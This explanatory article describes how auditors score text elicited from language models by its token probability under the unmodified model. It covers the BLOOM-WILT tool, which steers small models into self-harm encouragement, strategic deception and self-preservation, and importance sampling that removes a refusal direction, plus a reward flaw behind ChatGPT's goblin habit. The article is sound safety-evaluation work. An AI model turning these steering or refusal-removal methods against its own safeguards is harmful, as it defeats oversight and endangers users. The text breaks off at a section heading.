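# On-policy probability as a test of naturalness in text elicited from language models

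## How a language model assigns probability to a text

On-policy probability measures how likely a language model is to produce a given text by itself. Researchers who test models for bad behaviour use it to check their findings. Much of that testing is elicitation, a deliberate search for inputs or outputs in which a model shows a particular behaviour, and a thorough enough search can get almost any text out of almost any model. Researchers can score the text under the unmodified model, one small piece at a time, as one way to tell whether it reflects the model's own behaviour or is only a result of the search.

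In a typical dispute, an auditor (a person or, often now, another language model) shows a developer a transcript in which the developer's model misbehaves, and the developer asks whether the model would ever have written it. A harmless example is "goblin fixation", a quirk that turned up in ChatGPT, in which the model brings up goblins in an unrelated conversation. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026), which presents an automated auditing tool, uses it as a benign control. The developer has something to fix if a user asks for help with a budget and the model starts discussing goblins in its reply, but this is much less clear if the auditor wrote the first half of that reply.

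Skapars and Manino think developers are right to want plausible examples of failure. Engineers can inspect such an example for the cause, train the behaviour out with it, or use it to harden a monitor. But unconstrained searches often return inputs that no user would type, or outputs that the model would almost never produce, and neither helps prevent failures in ordinary use.

A version of the argument has already come up in court, where the New York Times sued OpenAI and cited near-verbatim copies of its articles that chatbots had produced. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024) reports that OpenAI called the outputs "highly anomalous" and said they came from "contrived attacks". In a filing quoted by Carrier Management (2024), OpenAI said the effort took "tens of thousands of attempts". It also said that nobody can get Times articles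 at will in ordinary use. The newspaper later demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the newspaper hoped to find users trying to get round its paywall. Counting attempts and reading user logs are both ways to estimate how often something happens. Token probabilities are another, and computing them requires only the model and the transcript.

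The *target model* is the unmodified model being tested, with its ordinary prompt and sampling settings. A text is *on-policy* if it was sampled from the target model's own distribution, with no steering, no inserted words and no help from another model. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is the rule by which an agent picks its actions; a language model's actions are the pieces of text it emits. Whether a text is on-policy depends on how it was produced, but the test scores only the text itself, in the hope that its probability will indicate whether it was produced this way.

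### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The book's toy model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

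To generate text, software draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. In the textbook's example, if the software draws "all", the model computes a new distribution for the token after "So long and thanks for all", and "the" has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end. Jurafsky and Martin point out that each rare token has a tiny probability, but there are so many of them that together they come up often enough to produce weird sentences.

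Most systems therefore reshape the distribution before drawing. The network outputs a score for each token, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax makes the distribution more peaked if the temperature is below 1 and flatter if it is above 1. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and cuts that of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95, and at 10 the four words are nearly equally likely. This matters for auditing because a token's probability depends on the sampling settings. A developer who serves the model at 0.5 can fairly object to a score that an auditor computed at 1.

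### Scoring a finished text

The probability of a whole reply follows from the chain rule of probability. Write $x$ for everything that precedes the reply and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ for its tokens. Then

$$P(y_1, \ldots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. In the textbook's example, "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Because the rule is exact, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) can treat a trained model as a probability distribution over texts, even though the network only computes one next-token distribution at a time.

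An auditor can find these factors for an existing text without sampling. The auditor feeds the prompt and the reply into the target model and, at each position, reads off the probability of the token that actually comes next. That token then becomes part of the context for the next position, even if the model rated another token higher. Engineers use the same procedure to train language models and call it teacher forcing. It works on any text, including a reply from the target model, a reply from a steered copy of it, or a paragraph typed by a human.

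The scoring model has to be the model under audit, though. Many papers use a different model to measure general fluency. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026), for instance, uses GPT-2, an old and small model, to check whether synthetic text resembles natural language. A good score there means that the text resembles ordinary writing by GPT-2's measure, but it doesn't show whether the model under audit would have written it.

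One practical problem is access. Shilpika and colleagues note that the probabilities are easy to get when a model runs locally, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. Skapars and Manino concede that their method cannot work where the interface returns only text. The test is therefore far better suited to developers auditing their own models, or to anyone auditing a model with published weights, than to outsiders auditing a closed model.

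A transcript also does not always determine its tokens. *Goblin* might be one token or several, and *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that the number of ways to split a text grows exponentially with its length. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, has one standard way to split a given text, but a model can generate the same text with a different split. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) gives a case in which a model produced the same German string once as 26 tokens and once as 28. An auditor who kept only the text and re-tokenised it might score a sequence that the model never sampled. Saving the token sequence along with the transcript avoids this problem. Strictly, the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenisations.

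A token's probability is not the same as a word's. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) found that many linguistic studies had confused the two. The tokenisers that GPT models use mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so the probability of the token "goblin" also covers every longer word that starts with it. The measures in this field all use token probabilities, so they avoid this error, but reading a score as "the chance of this word" would reintroduce it.

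### Why the raw product will not do

The product of the token probabilities is the probability of exactly this reply, but it is a poor score for comparing replies because every extra token multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. If a reply has 100 tokens and the target model gives each a probability of 0.9, the reply is highly predictable, yet the product is 0.9 to the hundredth power, or roughly 0.000027. A five-token reply with one very improbable token can score higher, as the worked example below does. A threshold on the product would therefore mostly reject long replies.

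Computers also round such products to zero once they become small enough, so the standard remedy is to add the logarithms of the probabilities instead (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). The negative logarithm of a token's probability is its *surprisal*. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and surprisal rises as the probability falls. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of one half gives a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in ten thousand gives 9.21 nats.

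Dividing the total surprisal by the number of tokens removes the automatic penalty for length. The exponential of that average is the *perplexity*:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right).$$

Perplexity can be read as an effective number of choices. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a language with three colour words, all equally likely at every step, which has a perplexity of exactly 3. If "red" instead has a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89, though the vocabulary still has three words. The chapter also cautions that perplexities from two models are comparable only if both use the same vocabulary. An auditor can therefore use perplexity to rank replies from one target model, but should not use it to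 rank models from different families.

### Three summary measures

Skapars and Manino report three numbers for the text they elicit, all computed from token probabilities under the unmodified target model. The *arithmetic mean* is the ordinary average of these probabilities. The *geometric mean* is the $T$-th root of the product of the $T$ token probabilities, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity. The *minimum token probability* is the lowest probability of any token in the text, or in a whole set of texts. Their paper gives the averages as percentages, but the example here uses fractions.

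Take a reply of five tokens, A to E.

| Token | Probability (fraction) | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| E | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

The arithmetic mean is 3.0001 divided by 5, or 0.60. The product of the five probabilities is 0.0000302, and its fifth root, the geometric mean, is 0.125, so the perplexity is 8. The minimum is 0.0001. Without token E, the arithmetic mean, geometric mean and minimum would be 0.75, 0.74 and 0.6, so the auditor's choice among them would hardly matter.

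The arithmetic mean, geometric mean and minimum differ because they measure different things. The arithmetic mean is the share of tokens that one would expect to match if the model redrew each position once with the preceding text held fixed, which here is three out of five. It barely depends on how improbable E is. If E had a probability of one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the arithmetic mean would still be 0.60. The geometric mean would drop from 0.125 to 0.05, because it averages surprisals and E already supplies almost nine tenths of the total. The minimum would fall a hundredfold, because it records only the least probable token. As a text gets longer, the minimum can only stay the same or fall. Skapars and Manino favour the geometric mean for their headline score as a compromise, since it is more sensitive to very improbable tokens than the arithmetic mean and less sensitive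 than the raw product. Experiments are needed to show how the three behave on real replies, which run to hundreds of tokens.

### Every score depends on a context

Each probability in the table is conditional on all the text before its token, including the earlier part of the reply. In an answer about household budgets, the first "goblin" may be extremely improbable, but the tenth may be fairly probable because nine others precede it. A *prefill*, which is text that someone else writes at the start of the model's reply, can likewise raise the probability of the tokens after it. An auditor who scores only those later tokens can find high probabilities in a reply that the model would never have begun itself.

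The probability of a text also depends on the prompt, part of which may be hidden. Deployed models usually run with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer puts before the user's words. Jurafsky and Martin mention one of 1,700 words. Leaving out the system prompt when scoring a text gives its probability under a slightly different model from the one people use.

In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) measured how much changing the prompt alters the probabilities a model assigns to the same text. They had the open model Llama-3.1-8B write poems of up to 100 tokens about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and recorded the probability of every token. Then they fed the same tokens back under other prompts. When the new prompt was a reworded request for the poem, token probabilities changed by 0.010 on average, on a scale from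 0 to 1. When it was a request to rate the poem, they changed by 0.034. With more wordings of both kinds, every switch from a writing prompt to a judging prompt still produced a larger average change than any switch between two writing prompts. The overall pattern held in four other models. The effect was strongest at the start of the poem and weakened as the poem took up more of the context.

Those small averages are absolute differences, which can hide large relative changes in the probability of rare tokens. If a new prompt raised the probability of token E from 0.0001 to 0.001, the absolute difference would be only 0.0009, but the geometric mean of the five-token reply would rise from 0.125 to 0.20. The timing of the differences is also a problem, because a prefill supplies the opening of a reply. Skapars and Manino use a short prefill because it helps keep safety-tuned models from refusing.

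A score means little unless the auditor reports what was in the context. Skapars and Manino generate replies with a second prompt that asks for the target behaviour, then score them without that prompt. This is the right method for measuring what the ordinary model would write. But the auditor's own messages stay in the context, and if they are strange, a reply can be highly probable given the conversation even though no user will ever see it.

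A developer who asks whether the model would ever have written a text may mean several things, and researchers have built tests on three of them. The first kind of test requires every token to be plausible to the target model. A *naturalness floor*, a rule that forbids any token below a set probability, can enforce this during the search. The second requires the whole response to be likely, or the behaviour to be likely when the probabilities of all the responses that would show it are added together. The third requires the prompt to be something a real user might type, and counts whatever the unmodified model samples in reply as the model's own.

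## The view that every token should be plausible to the model

Skapars and Manino think an auditor should look for failures that are probable under the target model, and their tool applies this standard to single tokens as well as whole replies. If an auditor inserts one word that the model would almost never generate, the later words can still look natural and the average token probability may barely change, but a rule that covers each token can reject that word. If every token passes, ordinary sampling could have produced the text with some luck.

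The main alternative is to estimate how often the model fails. Rare failures matter because a deployed model has far more conversations than any test can simulate. If a behaviour appears in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including it, but users will run into it about 100 times in 100 million conversations. A developer can use a good estimate of that rate to judge how urgent the problem is, but needs other evidence, such as a transcript, to help work out what triggers it and what to change in training.

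ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is a good example. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), it began subtly with GPT-5.1, without the sharp drop in an evaluation score that usually helps engineers find a cause. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of the word rose 175% after that model launched. OpenAI traced them to the training of a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, in which a reward for good answers had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI switched the personality off in March and removed the reward.

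Rates were useful here too, but only after someone had noticed the goblins. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That is nearly 80 times as many per response as in the other modes, which is a strong clue.

### Adaptive stress testing

Aviation engineers faced a version of this problem before language model researchers did. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches a simulator for the most likely path to a failure. The method looks for likely paths because an unconstrained search can make almost any system fail. For example, such a search could make an oncoming car swerve across the road too late for any self-driving system to avoid the crash, and engineers would learn little from that.

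Their main test case was ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it at the time. In the simulator, a learning algorithm controls the random parts of the environment, in this case mostly how the pilots fly when they have no instructions. Write $x_t$ for the random event at step $t$, $s_t$ for the state of the simulator and $E$ for the set of failure states. In a run of $n$ steps, the algorithm looks for

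$$\max_{x_1, \ldots, x_n} \; p(x_1 \mid s_1) \times p(x_2 \mid s_2) \times \cdots \times p(x_n \mid s_n), \quad \text{where the run ends in } E.$$

This product has the same form as the probability of a text, with random events in place of tokens. In practice the algorithm receives a reward of $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at every step. It also receives a bonus if the run ends in a failure, or otherwise a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. If the bonus and penalty are large enough, the algorithm first learns to reach a failure and then to find a more probable one.

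Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18 of them. Most came from a combination of factors, and some required very odd flying, such as a pilot who manoeuvres against the advice for several seconds before obeying it. They then searched 100 encounters between three aircraft and found 25 near-collisions. Some of these happened because the aircraft coordinated in pairs, so all three could receive conflicting messages and none would move out of the way. The developers already knew about this design flaw and were working on it, so the search had at least found a real fault that engineers could fix.

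The team also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and found 28 near-collisions. In the reverse search, they found 39. Ordinary simulations, which sample encounters at random and count the failures, had also shown ACAS X to be safer. In this case at least, searching for likely failures gave the same ranking as counting failures.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars. It reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures more efficiently than the tree search the aviation team had used, and that the failures it found were more probable.

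The results depend on the probability model, though. Some of the near-collisions involved a sudden, aggressive manoeuvre, and Lee and colleagues think these are even rarer than their model predicted. Real pilots get an early alert about nearby traffic, which the simulator left out. An auditor of a language model has one advantage, because the target model's own distribution gives the exact probability of each token in its reply. But this scores the system's own behaviour, whereas the aviation score covers what the environment does to the system. It assigns no probability to the user's messages, which are the closest thing to an environment in a chat.

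Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) stayed closer to the original form of adaptive stress testing when they applied it to language models in *ASTPrompter*. They trained one model to write conversation turns that are likely under the target model and lead it to produce unsafe text. They also argue that likely failures make better negative examples for safety training, but they infer this from other researchers' finding that models learn more effectively from low-perplexity text during pretraining. Skapars and Manino don't settle the question either, because they don't retrain any of the models they audit.

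Searching for likely failures does not measure how often a system fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks, and the last is the one that matters for certification. One likely failure may also be a poor guide to the others. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) criticises searches that converge on a single failure, such as the most likely one, when a system can fail in several different ways. *ProbeLLM* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models and recommends looking for recurring types of failure instead of isolated cases.

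This objection seems right about a single transcript. The aviation team addressed it by sorting their near-collisions into groups by hand. It also applies less to BLOOM-WILT than to a search for the single most likely failure, because BLOOM-WILT samples its replies and spreads them over 100 scenarios. Skapars and Manino found that the steered replies were about as varied across scenarios as ordinary ones.

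### The audit and its revised messages

BLOOM-WILT extends an existing tool called BLOOM. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), who presented it in *Bloom*, built it to measure how often and how severely a model shows a behaviour that the researcher names. An audit has four stages:

1. *Understanding.* An auditor model reads a description of the behaviour and works out what would count as showing it and why it matters.
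2. *Ideation.* The auditor invents a set of varied scenarios in which the behaviour might appear.
3. *Rollout.* The auditor plays the user in each scenario and the target model replies, usually for several turns.
4. *Judgement.* A judge model scores each transcript for how strongly the target model showed the behaviour.

Every result depends on the judge's scores. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judge models with human labels on 40 transcripts. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores and agreed with people most often at the top and bottom of the scale. Skapars and Manino mainly use a much smaller model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, as both auditor and judge, so they needed their own check of its scores.

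The original BLOOM runs its scenarios without steering, which makes sense for a tool that measures rates. But it doesn't adapt to the model under test, and if a behaviour is rare, most of the transcripts are useless to someone who wants examples. BLOOM-WILT keeps the other three stages unchanged and modifies the rollout in two places, one on each side of the conversation.

On the user's side, the auditor runs each scenario several times and revises its approach between rounds. The method, called G-PAIR, adapts an earlier attack in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. From the second round on, the auditor reads the last three transcripts and a log of every earlier strategy with its score. It then writes a new opening message and a new strategy, which also guides its later messages in that round. It is instructed to build on the best round so far, return to it if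 the latest round did worse, and make only small changes once the score is high. The auditor could cheat by just asking for the behaviour, so the judge is instructed to lower the score when it does.

### Tilting the target model's choices

On the model's side, BLOOM-WILT uses a method called LogitTilt to change how the software draws each token. Write $p$ for the target model's ordinary next-token distribution. Write $q$ for the distribution that the same model gives when it also has a system prompt asking for the behaviour and, for every behaviour except goblin fixation, a short prefill. LogitTilt combines the two as

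$$z = \log p + \beta \log q$$

and draws the next token from the softmax of $z$. A token's chance is therefore proportional to $p \times q^{\beta}$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering, and at $\beta = 0$ the model samples as usual. The extra prompt and the prefill exist only in the context that produces $q$, so neither appears in the transcript. Both distributions come from one set of weights, which means that the method needs no training and no second model.

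The formula multiplies the two probabilities, so a token is unlikely to be drawn if either one is close to zero. But a large $\beta$ can still give a good chance to a token that the ordinary model almost rules out. Skapars and Manino therefore add a naturalness floor at a probability of $10^{-4}$, or 0.01%. Before each draw, the software removes every token whose $p$ is below the floor, however high its $q$. If this removes every token, the software takes the one with the highest $p$. This should be very rare, because the model would have to spread its probability over more than 10,000 tokens. Token E from the earlier five-token reply would be kept, since its probability is exactly 0.0001.

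Here is one step with four tokens and $\beta = 3$, the strength Skapars and Manino used for goblin fixation on Qwen3.5-4B.

| Token | $p$ (fraction) | $q$ (fraction) | Tilted share | Share after the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.15 | 36.9% | 37.0% |
| C | 0.04995 | 0.30 | 59.0% | 59.2% |
| D | 0.00005 | 0.50 | 0.27% | 0% |

For token C, $p \times q^3$ is 0.04995 × 0.027, or about 0.00135. The four products add up to about 0.00229, so C's share is 59.0%. Token A, the most probable token under the ordinary model, falls from 70% to less than 4%. Token D is the most probable under the behaviour prompt, but its share is only 0.27% because its $p$ is so small. In a reply about household budgets, D might be the word "goblin" inserted abruptly into a sentence about rent, and C a word that leads into a metaphor.

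The floor matters even though D's share is only 0.27%, because that is about 55 times D's ordinary probability and a reply has many tokens. Skapars and Manino cap replies at 250 tokens. If every position offered a token like D, a 250-token reply would have about an even chance of containing at least one, compared with about 1% without steering. The floor removes D but keeps C, even though steering makes C far more likely than it ordinarily is. A token therefore counts as plausible here if the model might have produced it without steering, even if it usually wouldn't.

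Where $p$ and $q$ are the same, the formula has the side effect of favouring the most probable tokens more strongly. There, $z$ becomes $(1 + \beta) \log p$, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of $1/(1 + \beta)$, or 0.25 at $\beta = 3$. This could explain part of the results, but when Skapars and Manino offset it with a higher temperature in their main experiment, the behaviour score dropped only from 99.5% to 97.6%, so the steering itself accounts for most of the effect.

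The floor limits individual tokens, and two further steps limit the average. First, Skapars and Manino tune $\beta$ for each model and behaviour on 15 separate scenarios. They keep the value that elicits the most behaviour while the average token probability stays within three percentage points of the baseline's. Second, after the real run, they choose one round for each scenario. They rescale the behaviour scores and average token probabilities within the scenario to run from 0 to 1, then pick the round with the highest weighted sum of the two. They use the same weight for every scenario, chosen to give the highest average behaviour score while keeping the average token probability over all 100 scenarios at least as high as the baseline's. A single transcript can therefore fall below the baseline if others are far enough above it.

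In adaptive stress testing, Lee and colleagues search for the most probable failure they can find. Skapars and Manino instead search for the clearest failure they can find among transcripts that meet a required level of probability. Their transcripts are meant to be plausible by the target model's standards, but the method doesn't select for the model's most likely failures.

### What the audits found

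Skapars and Manino audited four open-weight models of 3 to 4 billion parameters for eight behaviours: racial bias, political bias, reinforcing a user's delusions, encouraging self-harm, dangerous medical advice, strategic deception, self-preservation and goblin fixation. They used 100 three-turn scenarios for each of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. As a baseline, they ran ordinary BLOOM eight times on each scenario and kept the best attempt. They ran BLOOM-WILT for five rounds, which took about the same computing time.

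Their main measure, *behaviour presence*, is the judge's score out of 10, averaged over the 100 transcripts and written as a percentage. Because it is an average score rather than a frequency, a presence of 50% could mean that half the transcripts show the behaviour blatantly or that all of them show it moderately. The judge's scores rarely go below 1, so a presence of about 10% means that the judge found almost none of the behaviour.

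The table gives each model's average over the eight behaviours, calculated from the 32 individual results, and its score on goblin fixation.

| Target model | Baseline, average | BLOOM-WILT, average | Baseline, goblins | BLOOM-WILT, goblins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72% | 95% | 11% | 86% |
| Phi-4-mini | 64% | 94% | 13% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53% | 96% | 12% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 52% | 54% | 11% | 12% |

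BLOOM-WILT beat the baseline in 30 of the 32 settings, but its advantage varied between models. Both losses were on Gemma-4-E4B, for self-harm encouragement and strategic deception, and some of the gains on that model were only one or two points, which could easily be noise. Five of the 30 gains, four of them on Gemma, also came with a lower average token probability than the baseline's. On the other three models, the gains were mostly large. Skapars and Manino suggest that Gemma sometimes refuses even under the behaviour prompt, so $q$ provides little guidance for the steering. They still found several transcripts with the maximum score in every setting, including those on Gemma.

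Their main result is for self-harm encouragement on Qwen3.5-4B, where behaviour presence rose from 51% to 100%. They studied this setting in the most detail, but the baseline scored lower on dangerous medical advice (30%) and goblins (12%). For self-harm encouragement, revising the auditor's messages without steering the model raised presence to 66%. Steering with LogitTilt without revising the messages raised it to 99.5%, so almost all of the gain came from steering.

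However, presence was already 99% when Skapars and Manino sampled from $q$ alone, with no mixing and no floor. A small model will usually produce a behaviour when prompted for it. But the text from $q$ alone was much less probable under the ordinary model than the mixed text, which scored above the baseline on average. The case for LogitTilt therefore depends on how much those probability scores matter.

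Since the judge's scores both selected the transcripts and produced the results, the method might just have found text that this particular judge scores highly. Skapars and Manino therefore had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rescore the transcripts for the headline setting. The baseline fell from 51% to 44%, revised messages alone from 66% to 55%, LogitTilt from 99.5% to 96% and BLOOM-WILT from 100% to 94%. Some drop is expected, because the first judge had helped choose the transcripts. Steering kept its large advantage, but the small extra gain from adding revised messages disappeared. A simpler steering method, which adds a fixed bonus to words related to the behaviour, lost its whole advantage, falling from 65% to 45%, about the same as the baseline.

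Under the baseline, Qwen3.5-4B looked safer than Llama-3.2-3B by more than 30 points on delusions, self-harm encouragement and medical advice, but under BLOOM-WILT that lead disappeared. Skapars and Manino think the BLOOM-WILT results are closer to the models' true worst case because the search finds more failures. But both models scored almost 100% on delusions and self-harm encouragement, and scores that close to the maximum cannot show a difference even if there is one. In the aviation tests, by contrast, the search and the ordinary simulations agreed on which system was safer.

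All four models are far smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots. Skapars and Manino chose models of similar size so that any differences would reflect safety training instead of scale, but they have not shown that the method works as well on a large model. Gemma, the newest of the four, resisted the method best. The method also requires token probabilities, which limits who can use it.

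The scenarios are also a weakness, because another language model invents them and some are contrived. A capable target model might recognise the test and not behave as it would with a real user. Skapars and Manino suggest starting from real user messages and running conversations of ten turns or more. Even then, the auditor would miss any failure that depends on a situation it did not set up.

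## The view that the whole response or behaviour should be likely

BLOOM-WILT produces clear examples of a failure but no estimate of how often it happens, and for some researchers the frequency is what matters. They try to measure the *behaviour probability*, which is the total probability that the target model shows a behaviour, summed over every response that counts as showing it. Write $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if a judge finds the behaviour in the reply and 0 if not. The behaviour probability is then

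$$B(x) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, h(y).$$

A model could mention goblins in many different replies to a question about household budgets. If there are a million such replies and each has a probability of one in a billion, the model will mention goblins in one reply out of a thousand, even though each particular reply is very unlikely.

Even a tiny $B$ matters when a model answers many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day. If each query has a one in a million chance of a harmful reply, the model produces one harmful reply a day on average.

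### Counting failures directly

The simplest way to estimate $B$ is to sample many replies to the same prompt and count the failures. Angell and colleagues did this with 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without using jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training). They first took one reply per request using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and then sampled 10,000 replies per request at a temperature of 1. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

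| Target model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge, a small model trained for the benchmark. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests even if the target model never misbehaved. The Olmo result suggests the judge makes fewer errors than that, since an error rate above roughly one in 50,000 would by itself have pushed Olmo past 17.9%. If the judge is equally reliable on the other models, most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B is real.

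Counting also requires many samples. The relative error of an estimate from $k$ samples is about $1/\sqrt{kB}$ when $B$ is small. If $B$ is one in 10,000, then 10,000 samples will contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. Reducing the error to 10% would take about a million samples for a single prompt.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs fewer samples because it draws them from a different model, the *proposal*, which misbehaves more often. Each reply then gets a weight that corrects for this. Write $Q(y \mid x)$ for the probability of the reply under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by $Q$ leaves the behaviour probability unchanged:

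$$B(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, h(y) = \sum_y Q(y \mid x)\, \frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\, h(y).$$

The last expression is an average over replies from the proposal, so an auditor can estimate it from $k$ sampled replies:

$$\hat{B}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, h(y_i), \quad \text{where } w_i = \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}.$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals $B$ on average over many repetitions. As a simplified example, suppose a model can give only three replies to the budget question.

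| Reply | $P$ (target) | $Q$ (proposal) | Weight | Contribution to $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goblin | 0.9989999 | 0.1 | 9.99 | 0 |
| Goblin in a fitting metaphor | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0025 | 0.001 |
| Goblin inserted abruptly | 0.0000001 | 0.5 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000001 |

Half of the sampled replies contain the abrupt goblin, but those replies contribute only about a ten-thousandth of the estimate. An auditor who counted goblins in the proposal's replies would report a rate of 90%, whereas the weighted average is 0.1%.

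Since the probability of a reply is a product over its tokens, so is its weight:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}.$$

One token that is very improbable under the target can therefore shrink the weight of a whole reply. Suppose that in the five-token reply A to E, E has a probability of 0.0001 under the target. If the proposal agrees with the target on A to D but gives E a probability of 0.5, the reply's weight is 0.0002. If E had a probability of 0.05 under the target and 0.3 under the proposal, the weight would be 0.17, more than 800 times as large. If E's probability under the target fell from 0.0001 to 0.00005, a naturalness floor at 0.0001 would ban E, but importance sampling would only halve the reply's weight.

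The weight is not a direct measure of naturalness, though. If the proposal also gives E a probability of 0.0001, the ratio is 1 and the reply keeps its full weight. Many small changes can also shrink a weight as much as one large change. If a proposal makes every token of a 100-token reply 10% more likely, the reply's weight is only 0.00007.

The proposal must be able to produce every failure the target can. This rules out reusing transcripts from a search with a naturalness floor, such as LogitTilt, because the estimate would omit every failure containing a token below the floor.

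The best possible proposal is the target's own distribution restricted to replies that show the behaviour. Every reply would then have a weight of exactly $B$, so a single sample would be enough to find $B$. Sampling from it is impractical, since the obvious way is to sample from the target until it fails. But it shows that a good proposal is a model that fails often and in the same ways as the target.

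### Building the proposal

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by steering the target's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They average the activations separately over harmful and harmless requests, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction as the model writes makes it comply more often. They also use two techniques to keep the proposal close to the target.

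The first is mixing. At each step, the software draws the next token from

$$(1 - \alpha)\, q + \alpha\, p,$$

where $q$ is now the steered model's distribution and $p$ the target's. The proposal can then produce anything that the target can. The ratio for each token also cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ no token can more than double the weight.

With the second technique, switching, the steered model writes only the first few tokens and the target writes the rest. The ratio for every later token is 1, so the weight depends only on the opening. The opening works like a prefill, and everything after it may be natural for the target, but the weight still reflects how unlikely the target was to begin that way.

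The team chooses the steering strength, the mixing proportion and the switching point by sampling replies under random settings on a tenth of the requests. They keep the setting that gives the harmful replies the highest probability, after weighting each reply by its probability under the target.

Most of the estimates from 1,000 samples per request agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also tested it on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on made-up facts, with 20 leading questions for each. The method was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

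These checks cover only failures common enough to appear in 10,000 direct samples. For some requests the method gives far smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and direct sampling on this scale cannot test those estimates. The method also requires the model's weights.

A more basic problem arises if the proposal rarely produces the form of the behaviour that is most common under the target. Suppose the target produces a subtle form with probability 0.0009 and a blatant form with probability 0.0001, for a total of 0.001. The proposal produces the blatant form half the time but the subtle form only once in 100,000 replies. In 99% of runs with 1,000 samples, the subtle form never appears and the estimate is about 0.0001, ten times too low. In most of the remaining runs, it appears once, with a weight of 90, and the estimate is about 90 times too high. The average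 over all runs is correct, but an auditor usually has only one run and could not detect the error from it.

### From one prompt to a whole deployment

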